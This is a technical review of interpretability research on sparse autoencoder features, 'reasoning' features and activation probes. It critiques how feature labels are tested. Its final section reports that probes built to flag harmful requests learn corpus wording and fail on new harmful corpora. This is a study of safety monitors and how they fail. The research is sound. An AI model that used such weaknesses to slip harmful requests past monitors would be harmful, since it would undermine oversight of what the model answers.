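GPT-2 XL and the GPT-4 of 2023 are both old models, and much of the work has moved from explaining neurons to explaining SAE features. Explanations have also become much cheaper. EleutherAI, which ran the decile experiments, estimated that its method could explain 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Using a stronger model to write explanations doesn't necessarily improve them much. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly higher than those by the smaller Llama 3.1 70B, and that both scored similarly to a human's.

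Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing neurons and features, still uses OpenAI's method. In May 2025 the site changed the explaining model's instructions to also include the output tokens that the neuron promotes. This might help explain units that are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one such feature, which led the model to write words about reputation but had no simple description of the inputs that activated it.

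The new instructions also tell the model to avoid wording like "phrases related to". Over 30% of the 2023 explanations contained "related to", and Huang and colleagues complained that nobody could tell what such an explanation predicted. For example, it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

A more specific explanation is easier to test, but not necessarily correct. In 2026, Neuronpedia listed two explanations for the first neuron in GPT-2 small. GPT-4 Turbo described it as responding to words for personal names or locations, while GPT-5 described it as responding to mentions of a particular basketball player and to repeated numerals. The site showed no score for either explanation.

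## Sparse autoencoder features that stay silent on similar text

Like the GPT-2 neurons, features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be inactive on text that fits their explanation. This error is hard to notice by reading the examples that activate a feature, because those examples can all be recipes even if the feature is inactive on most recipes.

### Training and labelling

Write x for the vector of a language model's activations at one token. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give the encoder and decoder of a standard SAE as

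a = max(0, W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The vector a holds the features' activations, which are never negative. The decoder multiplies each feature's fixed direction by its activation and adds up the results to get the rebuilt vector x̂. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i a_i

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second term penalises activation, with weight λ. A popular variant called Top-K drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations at each token.

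The training loss of a sparse autoencoder has no term for whether a feature covers a whole concept. If a feature that fires on only half of all recipes helps to rebuild the vectors with few active features, training will keep it.

Features are labeled after the autoencoder is trained. In a typical procedure, described by Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, a language model reads ten random texts on which a feature is active and ten on which it is not, then names a property that only the first ten share.

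Suppose 1% of all texts are recipes, and a feature is active on one recipe in five and on nothing else. All ten activating texts are recipes, so the label will be "recipes". The recipes that the feature misses make up 0.8% of all texts, so the chance that the ten inactive texts include one is

1 − (1 − 0.008)¹⁰ ≈ 8%

The feature would therefore nearly always get the same label as one that was active on every recipe. Activating examples show what fraction of the texts that activate the feature are recipes. Anyone who uses the feature to find recipes needs to know what fraction of recipes activate it, and the examples don't show that.

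### Testing features on newly written text

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often a feature is active on new texts similar to those that activate it. They ran 2 million tokens of text through the model and collected 15 activating snippets for each feature, with ten tokens of context on either side. GPT-4.1-mini then read the snippets and wrote ten new ones like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new snippets on which it is active.

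GPT-4.1-mini received no label for the feature. Labels can be too broad, and in early trials, adding them made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Without a label, a low score reflects the feature itself rather than a poor description of it.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features, and 2,061 passed two filters. Most of these scored well on sensitivity. A researcher would have most reason to trust the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, but 82 of those (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (about 2%) had 0.2 or less. Across all the tested features, the correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24.

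Ten texts per feature is a small sample. If the texts were independent, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, so some of the 82 features may have scored that low by chance. It would score 0.2 or less only about once in 13,000 times, so chance can't explain the 23 features that did.

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues showed raters several texts that activated a feature and one other text, without saying where that text came from. All the features had high interpretability scores.

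| Source of the further text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, but did not activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the activating texts |
| Another real activating text | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Generated for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The failed texts therefore looked almost as typical as real ones, and the raters called only one of the 62 unrelated. However, Tian and colleagues did some of the rating themselves, and texts for a random other feature are easy to reject, so the results don't show that the raters would have noticed a subtle difference. GPT-2's "days of the week" neuron responded to a day only within a particular kind of phrase, and a rater could easily have missed that. Even if the raters missed such a difference, the label would still mislead, because its readers would miss it too.

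Some failures came from how GPT-4.1-mini wrote the texts. In about 30% of them, five or fewer tokens came before the word that should have activated the feature, and these texts more often failed to activate it. Eight features with high interpretability scores had a sensitivity of zero, and for three of them the likely reason is that the texts began with the target word.

High sensitivity also doesn't mean that a label will hold on a new corpus. GPT-4.1-mini was told to match the variety of the examples without adding new kinds of variation. If the examples for a "charge" feature all came from crime reports, it would write more crime reports, and the feature could score 1.0 even if it never activated on "charge" in a physics forum. Low scores are more surprising because the test texts are so similar to the examples.

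### What the filters leave out

The 2,061 features are about a fifth of the sample and are not representative of it, because two filters determined which features remained. One removed features with fewer than 15 activating snippets in 2 million tokens, so the results don't cover rare concepts. The other removed features that were inactive on more than 10% of their own snippets when the surrounding text was cut.

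The second filter is reasonable because a feature that needs a whole paragraph of context would fail on any short text, however good the imitation. But it removes many of the features that depend most on context, which token-level explanations are least likely to explain well. Simple features that respond to a word or short phrase are probably overrepresented among those that remain, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge.

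In a separate set of 112 smaller SAEs, this filter raised the average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Neither number is a reliable average for all features. The unfiltered average counts some features as insensitive only because the texts were short, and the filtered average leaves out over a third of the features.

Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. The second filter removed 79% of features in the larger SAEs and 51% in the smaller ones, so the two averages cover differently selected groups. However, the decline remained when Tian and colleagues changed the cut-off or adjusted for how often features were active. It also appeared in all seven types of SAE they tried, including one designed to avoid the problems of having many features.

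### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examines one well-understood cause of these gaps, using features that seem to stand for the first letter of a word. These features are convenient to test because anyone can check a word's first letter.

In one sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 looks like a "starts with S" feature. It is active on most tokens that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but inactive on "short". Another feature, 1085, is active on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". The model can still spell the word, so it still has the information about the first letter, which feature 1085 has absorbed.

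The training loss explains why. Write s for the direction that represents "starts with S" and w for whatever else distinguishes "short", and suppose that they are at right angles and have length 1. The model's vector at "short" is s + w. An SAE whose decoder directions also have length 1 can rebuild this vector perfectly in two ways:

| Features active on "short" | Activations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
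| One for s and one for w | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| One for the combined direction (s + w)/√2 | √2 | 1.41λ |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent the word "short" with two features, one for "starts with S" and one for "short", or with a single "short" feature that includes the "starts with S" direction. Using one feature has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The "starts with S" feature is still useful for other words, but it doesn't activate on "short", which is called absorption. Top-K SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but combining the directions lets them use one of their k active features for something else, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in those SAEs too.

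They also produced absorption in a small artificial example with four known directions, one present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rare directions occur only together with the common one, just as "short" occurs only with an initial S. The SAE's feature for the common direction became inactive whenever that rare direction was present, so it missed a fifth of the cases it should have covered (5% out of 25%).

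To confirm that feature 1085 carries the first letter, Chanin and colleagues prompted the model to name the first letter of "short" and set features to zero one at a time. Removing feature 1085 hurt the correct answer far more than removing any other. When they took the "starts with S" direction out of feature 1085 and repeated the test, removing the feature had little effect. Only a small part of feature 1085's direction points towards "starts with S", about a fifth as much as for feature 6510. But it is about five times as active on "short", so it contributes a similar amount.

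Absorption leaves a broad feature with exceptions that follow no obvious pattern, and each exception may belong to a different narrow feature. In ordinary feature splitting, by contrast, a broad feature divides into narrower ones that are easy to name. For example, one SAE had separate features for capital L and small l, and a researcher who finds both can combine them.

A lookup table that records "short" as zero would predict feature 6510 correctly on almost any corpus, provided that context matters little. The readable rule fails, and how often it fails depends on the corpus. If the absorbed words make up 5% of the S-words in news but 20% in a forum about short selling, the feature misses four times the share of S-words in the forum.

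Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active features per token. This pattern is consistent with the decline in sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured, though their test doesn't separate absorption from other causes.

The measured rates are probably too low. Chanin and colleagues counted a case only when the main features were completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominated. They also could not measure absorption after layer 17 of the model, because by then the information about the first letter has moved to a later position in the text. But spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy, since "short" always starts with S, so the rates for first letters may not apply to looser concepts such as sarcasm.

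### How the training corpus changes the features

A feature can also have gaps because the SAE saw too few examples of a concept in training. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs for the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained one on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and kept everything else the same. The table shows how much of the variance in the model's activations each SAE reconstructed.

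| Training corpus | Tested on chats | Tested on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

On average, each SAE did about five to seven percentage points worse on the other corpus. The gap was much larger for refusal, a concept that matters in chats. The researchers computed a "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's activations after harmful and harmless instructions. One feature from the chat SAE approximated this direction better than 32 features from the Pile SAE combined.

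The closest features in the two SAEs also seemed to represent different things. The one from the chat SAE was mostly active at the end of a harmful request, just before the model's reply. The one from the Pile SAE responded more to individual words, and was often active on or around words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Kissane and colleagues suggest that the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions, so an SAE with only about 32,000 features would be unlikely to use one for such instructions.

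Two SAEs normally differ somewhat even when they are trained on the same corpus. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights of an SAE with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, and the two runs shared just 30% of their features. Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE for each combination of model and corpus, so chance could explain part of their result. But they saw the same pattern in a second pair, trained on the version of Qwen from before its chat training. In that pair, the SAE trained on chat data rebuilt the refusal direction better than the chat model's Pile SAE did, so the corpus mattered more for this concept than which version of the model supplied the activations.

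Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested in *FaithfulSAE* whether some corpora give more repeatable features than others. They suspected that text unlike a model's own training data would give unstable features, so they had each model generate the text used to train its SAEs, given only a beginning-of-text marker. They trained two SAEs with different starting weights on each corpus and counted the features that had a close match in the other SAE. For two Pythia models, they compared the generated text with three collections of instructions and answers.

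| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by the model itself | 71% | 29% |
| Alpaca | 71% | 22% |
| Open-Instruct | 71% | 22% |
| FLAN | 61% | 13% |

The results for the larger model fit Cho and colleagues' theory. In the smaller one, only FLAN stands out, and each figure comes from a single pair of runs. The comparison with ordinary web text did not fit the theory, since in all five models tested, SAEs trained on the Pile had more matching features than SAEs trained on the model's own text. Cho and colleagues think the web text was already familiar to these models and more varied than the text the models generated.

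The generated text did better on another measure, the share of "fake" features, which are those active on more than 10% of random token sequences. This share was lower with generated text in five of seven models. Individual features were not read, so it remains unclear whether labels from such SAEs would hold better on new text.

### Choosing a feature on one corpus

Even when an SAE contains a suitable feature, a search on one corpus can pick the wrong one. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that show whether a question is answerable. They searched on SQuAD, a standard dataset of passages paired with questions, some of which the passage does not answer. The best features were right about 80% of the time there, compared with about 90% for a probe trained on the model's full activations.

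They then tried the same features on other kinds of unanswerable question. At a late layer, several features worked well on equations with a missing variable, and a few worked on questions about the age of a named person, who was either a celebrity or unknown. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions about a passage, even though these look much more like SQuAD than the equations or age questions do. Combining several features improved the results on SQuAD but did no better elsewhere than the best single feature.

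At an earlier layer, the SAE had good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but they weren't the ones the SQuAD search had found. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the usual search can fail even when good features are available. That is plausible, but with 131,000 features to choose from, some will fit any test set by chance, as in the random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues. A fair test would be to choose the features on one set of equations and check them on another kind of maths problem.

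### Labels tested on three corpora

Jiang and colleagues tested labels on new text more directly. They used SAEs for two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Both SAEs were trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, and their labels came from the same chats. They ran the SAEs on 1,000 texts from each of three corpora: the Pile, abstracts of biology papers, and GPT-5's replies to chat prompts. For 100 features per corpus, another language model judged which texts had the property described by the feature's label, and the researchers used an F1 score to measure how well the feature's activity matched those judgements.

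The scores for the 70B model's features had a similar spread on all three corpora. The 8B model's scores were also fairly stable across corpora, but varied more between features. Jiang and colleagues conclude that labels are fairly robust to a change of domain. This is the most encouraging result so far for reusing SAE labels. It may mean that labels made from varied conversations are less prone to the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

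It is weaker evidence than it first appears, however. The researchers sampled only features that were active in more than 10% of the texts in the corpus under study. Such common features probably stand for general properties of writing, which are less tied to one subject, and they also score fairly well by luck. If a feature is active on a share p of texts and the label applies to an unrelated share q, the expected F1 is about

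2pq / (p + q)

which is 0.5 when both are one half, but only 0.01 when both are 1%. In addition, a feature had to be common in a corpus to be sampled there, so the three groups may contain different features. Similar scores for the groups don't show that any particular label worked equally well on all three corpora. Equal scores can also be equally mediocre, and Jiang and colleagues themselves say that raising them will take more fundamental changes to SAEs than a bigger language model.

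The results were less favourable when the researchers used the labels to search for texts. They found features related to a query, such as "uses concepts from information theory", and ranked texts by how active those features were. This worked better on chat replies, model reasoning and the Pile than on biology abstracts and short stories. New labels made from the Pile and the chats improved results on similar text, and the researchers suggest that search works best on text like the corpus used for labelling.

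One query was for texts in the Pile that contain a programming question. The top feature had the label "The user is asking for mathematical or programming explanations", which makes sense for a chat but not for a web page with no user. The SAE search scored 0.20 on this query, while a method using ordinary text embeddings scored 0.76. The search combined several features, so the wording of one label may not fully explain the low score. But a search for a specific property depends on a few narrow features, which the F1 test mostly left out.

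## "Reasoning" features that respond to words such as "wait"

It is much harder to tell whether a model is reasoning than whether a text is a recipe. Researchers have mostly looked for "reasoning features" by comparing text that spells out its reasoning with text that does not. The two kinds of text also differ in wording, so it is easy to mistake a feature that responds to a few typical words for one that represents reasoning.

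### How researchers pick reasoning features

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer. These traces are full of words like "wait", "but" and "let". Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) proposed in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* that such words correspond to particular moments of reasoning inside the model.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ways of choosing these features. Galichin and colleagues listed reasoning words and looked for SAE features that activate selectively on them. Another group looked for features that make the model more likely to write such words. Many others use contrastive selection. They run the model on reasoning traces and on other text, then keep the features whose activations differ most.

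*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) searched a small Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 for features that affect the probability of "wait", and found that features that suppress the word matter as well as those that promote it.

*Resa* (2025) instead counted the features that were active when the model received a prompt telling it to think. It then trained 26 models, each using an SAE at a different layer, to see whether layers with more of these features produced better models. The best model scored 49.4% and used a layer with none of these features, while the model that used the layer with the most (five) scored 47.7%.

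### What steering can show

Researchers often support a feature's label by steering, which means adding the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations while it writes:

x′ = x + γ · f_max · w

Here x is the activation vector, w the decoder direction, f_max the feature's highest activation on the reasoning corpus and γ the chosen strength. Ma and colleagues review earlier work in which steering with reasoning features made the reasoning longer and the model more confident. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), steering a feature labelled as a marker of surprise or realisation improved accuracy on Countdown, a number puzzle, compared with steering randomly chosen features.

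Such a result shows that the feature affects the output, but a simple word feature could have the same effect. If steering makes the model write "wait" more often, the rest of the network will tend to reconsider the answer, because reconsideration usually follows "wait" in a reasoning trace.

Researchers can also get this effect without a feature. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) describes "budget forcing", which adds "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively" up to six times when the model would otherwise stop thinking. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work where similar simple changes substantially improved test scores.

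Their own steering test is also hard to interpret. They steered Gemma 3 12B with each of three contrastively selected features. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. On 30 competition maths problems, the model got eight right without steering, and six, three and eight with it. Some of these changes are large, although the paper's abstract calls them minimal. The steering may have garbled the model's answers, because the researchers added twice the feature's highest activation, and 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

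### Selecting the candidates

Ma and colleagues count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three conditions. It must be reliably more active on reasoning than on other text. It must not activate on ordinary text just because it contains typical reasoning phrases. And it must stay active when someone rewords the reasoning.

They used two reasoning corpora. One was s1K-1.1, which has traces for 1,000 hard maths problems, and the other was General Inquiry, with about 6,000 questions and traces on a wide range of subjects. The ordinary text came from the Pile. They took 1,000 texts from each corpus, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages relative to the spread:

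d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / s

s² = [(n_R − 1)s_R² + (n_N − 1)s_N²] / (n_R + n_N − 2)

Here n_R and n_N are the numbers of reasoning and ordinary texts, and s_R and s_N are the standard deviations of the feature's activation in each group. The top 100 features became the candidates.

By convention, a d of 0.8 counts as large. At that value, if the activations follow bell curves, a random reasoning text activates the feature more than a random ordinary text does about 71% of the time. The candidates' average d was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments, so even they did not separate the two kinds of text very well. Many would probably not have met the first condition under a strict reading.

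The candidate "reasoning features" also depended heavily on the corpus. For the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features on s1K were also in the top 100 on General Inquiry, although about one would be expected by chance.

Cutting the texts to 64 tokens probably also affected the selection. If these were the first 64 tokens, as the paper's appendix suggests, they would cover little more than the opening of a long trace. A model usually writes "wait" later, when it finds a mistake, so the method may have favoured features for openings such as "First, I need to".

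### Inserting a feature's top words into ordinary text

The next step, token injection, tests whether a few words are enough to activate a candidate. The researchers made a word list for each feature from the reasoning corpus. They then inserted three of the feature's ten highest-ranking tokens into 500 ordinary texts and measured how much the activation rose, again as Cohen's d. They tried eight insertion methods, including putting the tokens at the front, scattering them through the text and inserting two- or three-token phrases. They classified each feature by the method that had the largest effect.

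The main experiments covered Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters and the small DeepSeek model. The table pools the candidates for each model family.

| Models | Large rise (d ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 and DeepSeek | 44% | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 18% | 26% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 | 4% | 10% | 34% | 53% |

In the main experiments, the number of features with a large rise ranged from 23 to 66 out of 100 on s1K and from 25 to 47 on General Inquiry.

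Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of the candidate features responded to the inserted words across 22 configurations (combinations of model, layer, corpus and ranking method). That range is correct only for the 14 main configurations. Including the other models and two alternative ways of ranking features widens it to 43% to 96%.

The range includes small rises in activation. At a d of 0.2, a text with the inserted words activates the feature more than a text without them only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the words had no effect. Calling such a feature a word detector would be misleading. For Gemma 2, most of the responses were small, and only one to six candidates per configuration had a large rise. Word detectors therefore seem common among contrastively selected features in some models and rare in others.

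Taking the best of eight insertion methods adds few false positives by chance. With 500 texts in each group, d has a standard error of about √(2/500), or 0.063, so even with eight tries, a feature that the words did not affect would reach 0.2 less than 1% of the time. A bigger concern is that Ma and colleagues report no control in which they inserted unrelated words. Putting three tokens in front of a text may disturb some features whatever the tokens are, and this method had the largest effect for about 70% of the features in the one configuration that they broke down by method.

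In the same configuration, Gemma 3 12B at layer 22 on s1K, the size of the effect depends heavily on whether it is measured by the mean or the median. Inserting the words into ordinary text raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, only about a third of the way to the 144 measured on reasoning text.

Injection can also miss features that respond to a fixed phrase. Two of the General Inquiry features that Ma and colleagues classed as context-dependent were active on "I" in "First, I need to". Inserting "I" on its own has little effect, and the phrase is longer than anything they inserted.

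On General Inquiry, 63% to 78% of the candidate features had over half of their activation on 30 tokens, compared with 30% to 52% on s1K. But the General Inquiry candidates mostly had fewer large rises in activation. This may be partly because a feature with a short word list can still respond to those words only in certain phrases.

### Searching for counterexamples

The candidates with a negligible rise went on to another test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro used a feature's top tokens and some highly activating texts to propose a pattern that the feature might respond to. In each round, it wrote five non-reasoning texts with that pattern and five paraphrases of reasoning texts that avoided the original wording.

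A non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half of its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended after finding three of each or after ten rounds. Gemini then classified the feature as a genuine reasoning feature or not.

Ma and colleagues tested 248 features from the main experiments in this way, and none passed. Another 117 features from Llama and Gemma 2 failed. One of the "First, I need to" features was about equally active when the writer was planning a solution and when they were about to wipe a table. Another feature, 14872, was inactive on a paraphrase about sharing 17 sweets between two children, although the reasoning was still there.

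Some of the other counterexamples are less convincing. Feature 14872's activation on a text about working out whether a car's tyres need air counted as an error, but the text involves checking the recommended pressure and comparing the tyres, which many people would call reasoning. One supposed paraphrase for feature 491 stated only that surrounding information helps AI systems interpret ambiguous queries, so the feature arguably should have been inactive. Gemini wrote the hypotheses, wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdicts, and Ma and colleagues report no independent check by people.

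The test is also so strict that a fairly good feature would probably fail it. Ten rounds allow 50 attempts at each kind of error. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of producing an error, the chance of at least three errors of a given kind is 89%, and the chance of at least three of each kind is 79%.

However, most of the features failed much more clearly than that. The search ended within two rounds for 75% of them, which means that at least three of at most ten attempts succeeded for each kind of error. (This figure covers 153 features, and the paper doesn't explain the difference from 248.)

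The study lacks a control that should pass the test. The researchers could have run the same search on features for a simpler concept, such as French text, to see whether any survive ten rounds. Without this control, the result of "none out of 248" could partly reflect how hard the test is. Tian and colleagues found that features for other subjects can also be inactive on text that fits them.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusions to single features chosen by contrastive methods. A feature might respond to a mixture of cue words and reasoning, or the model might represent reasoning across many features. They recommend treating a difference in activation as a hypothesis to test, and they still consider such features useful for steering.

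They also did not test the published features individually. For the DeepSeek model, they used an SAE from Galichin and colleagues, but selected their own candidate features by Cohen's d instead of the list of words used in the earlier work.

### A feature that did not follow the words

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that behaved differently. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, prompts such as "Think" and "Solve carefully" activated it, some more strongly than an explicit request to reason step by step. When the researchers told the model to use expressions such as "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without doing any calculations, the feature was less active than when they simply asked for the answer.

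This is good evidence that those three words are not enough to activate the feature. The paper goes further and says its results confirm a link to reasoning computation. But the researchers chose the words themselves rather than taking them from the feature's own word list, so another word or phrase could still explain the activation. Token injection with the feature's top tokens would be a stricter test.

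### Why a sparsity penalty could favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why SAEs might pick up cue words more easily than reasoning. They write the activation vector on a reasoning text as

h = a·v + b·g

The direction v represents a cue, such as the word "wait", and is the same in every trace. The random vector g represents everything that varies between traces, such as the phrasing and the order of the steps. Because g is spread evenly over m other directions, its contribution to h has a typical size of only b/√m in each of them.

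The SAE already has a feature for every direction, all at right angles, and minimizes the error in reconstructing h plus a penalty of λ times the total activation. The best solution reduces the amount in each direction by λ/2, or sets it to zero if it was smaller than λ/2. This shrinks the cue slightly but can remove almost all of the varied content.

For example, take a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, so that each amount shrinks by 0.2. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. The varied content does worse as it spreads over more directions:

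| Number of directions | Typical size in each | Share of squared length kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% |

The theorem gives an upper limit on how much of the varied content survives. With u = λ√m/(2b), its expected squared length after shrinking is at most

b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u

which falls exponentially as m grows. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for Top-K SAEs, which can keep only a small part of the varied content because they allow a fixed number of active features. This is a separate effect from absorption.

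The result depends on the strong assumption that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If all backtracking shared a direction regardless of wording, the SAE would keep that direction as readily as it keeps the one for "wait". The theorem shows that a sparsity penalty favours whatever stays the same across traces, but it can't show that only the words stay the same. It also assumes that the SAE has already found the right directions, and doesn't cover how training would find them. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of SAE training.

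### Training on chunks of text

If backtracking does have a stable direction, it may be easier to find in a whole passage than at a single token. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes training SAEs on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. The simplest version, Mean-Chunk, learns to reconstruct the average of the model's activations over a chunk. In a chunk of 128 tokens, whatever is specific to one "wait" contributes less than 1% of the average, while a signal present throughout the chunk keeps its full strength. Another version, Cross-Chunk, learns to predict the average of the neighbouring chunk, which may use different words.

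The researchers trained these SAEs on a middle layer of Qwen3.5 9B, along with two token-level SAEs, BatchTopK and Temporal. They then tested the SAEs on five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. A DeepSeek model wrote 500 passages for each kind, 400 for choosing the best feature in each SAE and 100 for testing it. The researchers set each feature's threshold so that its activation would exceed the threshold on at most 5% of a sample of ordinary texts.

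The DeepSeek model also wrote two new versions of each test passage, one that kept the reasoning but removed the typical words and one that kept some of the words but removed the reasoning. The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the backtracking passages without the typical words. Both token-level features detected under 5%, no better than their rate on ordinary text.

The comparison favours the chunk-level SAEs, though. The researchers removed words from the reasoning passages, including those that had activated the token-level features, but kept the same words in the passages without reasoning. They did not do the same for words that the chunk-level features might rely on, as a fair comparison would require. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test is built around the token-level SAEs, and say that this suits their purpose of finding reasoning that lacks obvious cues.

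Backtracking was also a favourable example. The paper's overall score, taken over all five kinds of reasoning, averages how often a feature detects reasoning without the typical words and how often it stays below the threshold on typical words without reasoning. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%. Three settings of Joint-Chunk, which combines the two chunk methods, scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, not much better than the 50% that a feature would score if it never responded to anything. Temporal's very low score would be expected if its features mostly follow words.

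Temporal detected more reasoning than any other SAE in the original passages, which had the usual wording. Token-level features may therefore work well on new texts that use the same words. The scoring method also affects the results. When Wang and colleagues averaged BatchTopK's activations over chunks and reset the thresholds, its detection rate on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, but the rate at which it correctly rejected passages that had the words but no backtracking rose by 24 points.

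A language model separately judged 1,000 random features from each SAE. It classified 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk features as having a stable meaning that no simple surface rule could explain, compared with 17.2% of the BatchTopK features. All of these results come from one layer of one model, and the reasoning passages came from a single family of language models. A more informative test would choose a backtracking feature on these passages and then try it on human writing, such as discussions in which mathematicians correct their own proofs.

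## Probes for harmful requests that learned wording

Researchers also use the comparison that produces "reasoning features" to detect harmful requests. They collect harmful and ordinary requests, run a language model on both, and train a probe on the model's activations to distinguish the two. The probe takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway, and it could flag a dangerous request before the model answers. It can still end up relying on words and phrasing, even though it doesn't use a word list.

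### How the probes work

The probe usually looks at the model's activation vector r at the last token of the request, which can draw on everything before it. A linear probe computes

score = w · r + b

and calls the request harmful if the score is above zero. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, used the model's last layer and a support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups.

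The researchers first repeated the standard test. They took up to 500 requests each from a harmful corpus and an ordinary one, trained a probe on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. Accuracy was consistently above 98%. Earlier studies had taken such results as evidence that the model represents harmfulness, since the probe can't have memorised requests it never saw, and such a simple classifier can only succeed if the activations already separate the two groups.

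However, the two groups also came from different corpora, and any differences in length, punctuation or phrasing between the corpora remain in the held-out requests. A probe that had only learned to recognise which corpus a request came from would score just as well.

### Testing on other corpora

Wang and colleagues then trained probes on Alpaca, a corpus of ordinary instructions, and one of two harmful corpora, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested the probes on Dolly, which is harmless, and on HarmBench and AdvBench, which are harmful. The table shows the range of accuracies across seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

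| Harmful corpus in training | Held-out requests, same corpora | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The fairly high scores on Dolly don't show that the probes recognised harmless requests, because a probe that labelled every request harmless would score 100% on Dolly and 0% on the other two corpora. Many of these probes came close to that. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training corpus, the probe did even worse at telling the corpora apart, flagging a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench as harmful. One probe for Gemma 3 27B, for example, flagged 20.8% of Dolly requests but only 16.5% of HarmBench requests.

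Changing the threshold would help only to a limited extent. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. If we draw one harmless Dolly request and one harmful HarmBench request at random, the Gemma probe above flags only the Dolly request in 20.8% × 83.5%, or 17%, of cases. In all these pairs the harmless request scores higher, so the probe's AUC on these two corpora can't be above 0.83.

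The failure occurred across different layers and types of model. On AdvBench, probes on the first layer scored 23% to 33%, those on a middle layer 32% to 46%, and those on models without chat training 33% to 47%. The first-layer probes still scored 94% to 98% on their own corpora, which suggests that telling these corpora apart takes very little of the model's processing.

### Separating content from form

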